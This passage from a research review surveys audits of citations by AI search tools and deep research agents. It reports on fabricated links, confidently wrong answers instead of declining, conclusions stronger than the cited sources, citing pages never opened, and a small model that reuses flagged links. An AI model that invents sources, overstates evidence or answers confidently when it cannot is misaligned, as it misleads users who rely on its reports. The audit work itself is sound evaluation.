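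The audits also differ in their questions and judges. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in overviews about health, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated 57% for the same product five months later. Xu's team used popular searches, many of them only a few words long, while Agnoli's team used questions that averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation. The teams also split the answers differently and used different judges. Google may have changed the product in between. Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so the share of the gap due to each cause is unknown.

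Figures can therefore be compared over time only within one audit. The 51.5% from 2023 and the 58.7% for AI-Q in 2026 come from different questions, judges and kinds of system, so the increase is not reliable evidence of progress.

### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether about 23,000 links from ten systems led to pages that exist. When a link was dead, they looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A copy showed that the page had existed and gone offline, so they counted a dead link as fabricated only if the archive had no copy.

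Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode fabricated the largest share, 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Together, the two research modes fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models, but this gap reflects Gemini more than research modes in general, because Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the research links.

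Rao and colleagues' rates aren't quite lower bounds, although the paper describes them that way, because the archive is incomplete and a real page it missed would count as fabricated. The rates also leave out any invented address that happens to open a page.

Visitors to Search Arena tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a second test, however, GPT-5.1 gave more links per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro (46 versus 11), but a larger share of them were dead (8.5% versus 4.2%). Dead links were especially common on medical questions, where they made up 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links, compared with 4% on mathematics.

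Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight search tools in early 2025 by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Several tools made up links or pointed to copies on other sites, and they seldom declined to answer when they couldn't answer correctly. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

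Fabricated links are easier to fix than unsupported claims. WebGPT's browser ruled out fabricated links from the start. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10 to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked it, but most of the unclassified links worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

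### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Checking one sentence against one page can miss errors in the conclusions a report draws from its sources together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied such errors in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, using some of the newest models in any of these audits. In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than its main rival. One cited paper did report that people preferred that method's images. But a table in the same paper showed that the method scored lower on another test, and other cited papers found the rival competitive.

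One language model searches the cited documents for evidence supporting a report's conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then rates the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The method resembles the debate that Nakano and colleagues proposed to address cherry-picked references, except that both sides can use only documents the report already cites.

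On the largest question set, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or higher, which Singha Roy and colleagues regard as materially misleading. The share was 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Some of the scoring is a matter of taste, since any short conclusion leaves out qualifications and a judge that has just read a list of objections may score it harshly. But the gap between 27% and 93% is too large for taste to explain, because the same judge scored all the systems.

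GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Its search results may have included extracts from the others, but those extracts are very unlikely to have covered limitations mentioned further down the page.

### Outcomes without causes

All these audits measure finished answers. They can't isolate what citation training contributed, because developers don't publish enough about how they trained the models or how their products choose links.

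Onweller and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of models, since they kept the agent and instructions the same. The 38-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini must therefore largely reflect the models themselves. But the two differ in size, data and every stage of training, so a reward for good citations is only one possible cause of the gap. Other differences between products may not come from training at all. Hirsch and colleagues improved AI-Q's citations by adding a single instruction. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's research mode fabricates fewer links because it can cite only pages it has visited, but they say they cannot confirm this from outside.

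Outside researchers can at least compare a model's answers with and without search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent 1,000 real users' prompts to four models. When a model chose to search, they also collected an answer to the same prompt with search turned off, and a language model rated the factuality of both answers out of 5.

| Model | Prompts it searched for | Factuality without search | With search |
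|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Search helped three of the models and slightly hurt the fourth, which used it most. The ratings are rough, since the judge came within one point of human raters only 67 to 77% of the time. Amani and colleagues also found claims that came from search results the answer never cited, so users got some of the benefit of search without links to the sources.

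Auditors cannot switch citation training on and off in the same way. They would need versions of a model from before and after that training, but developers release only the finished model.
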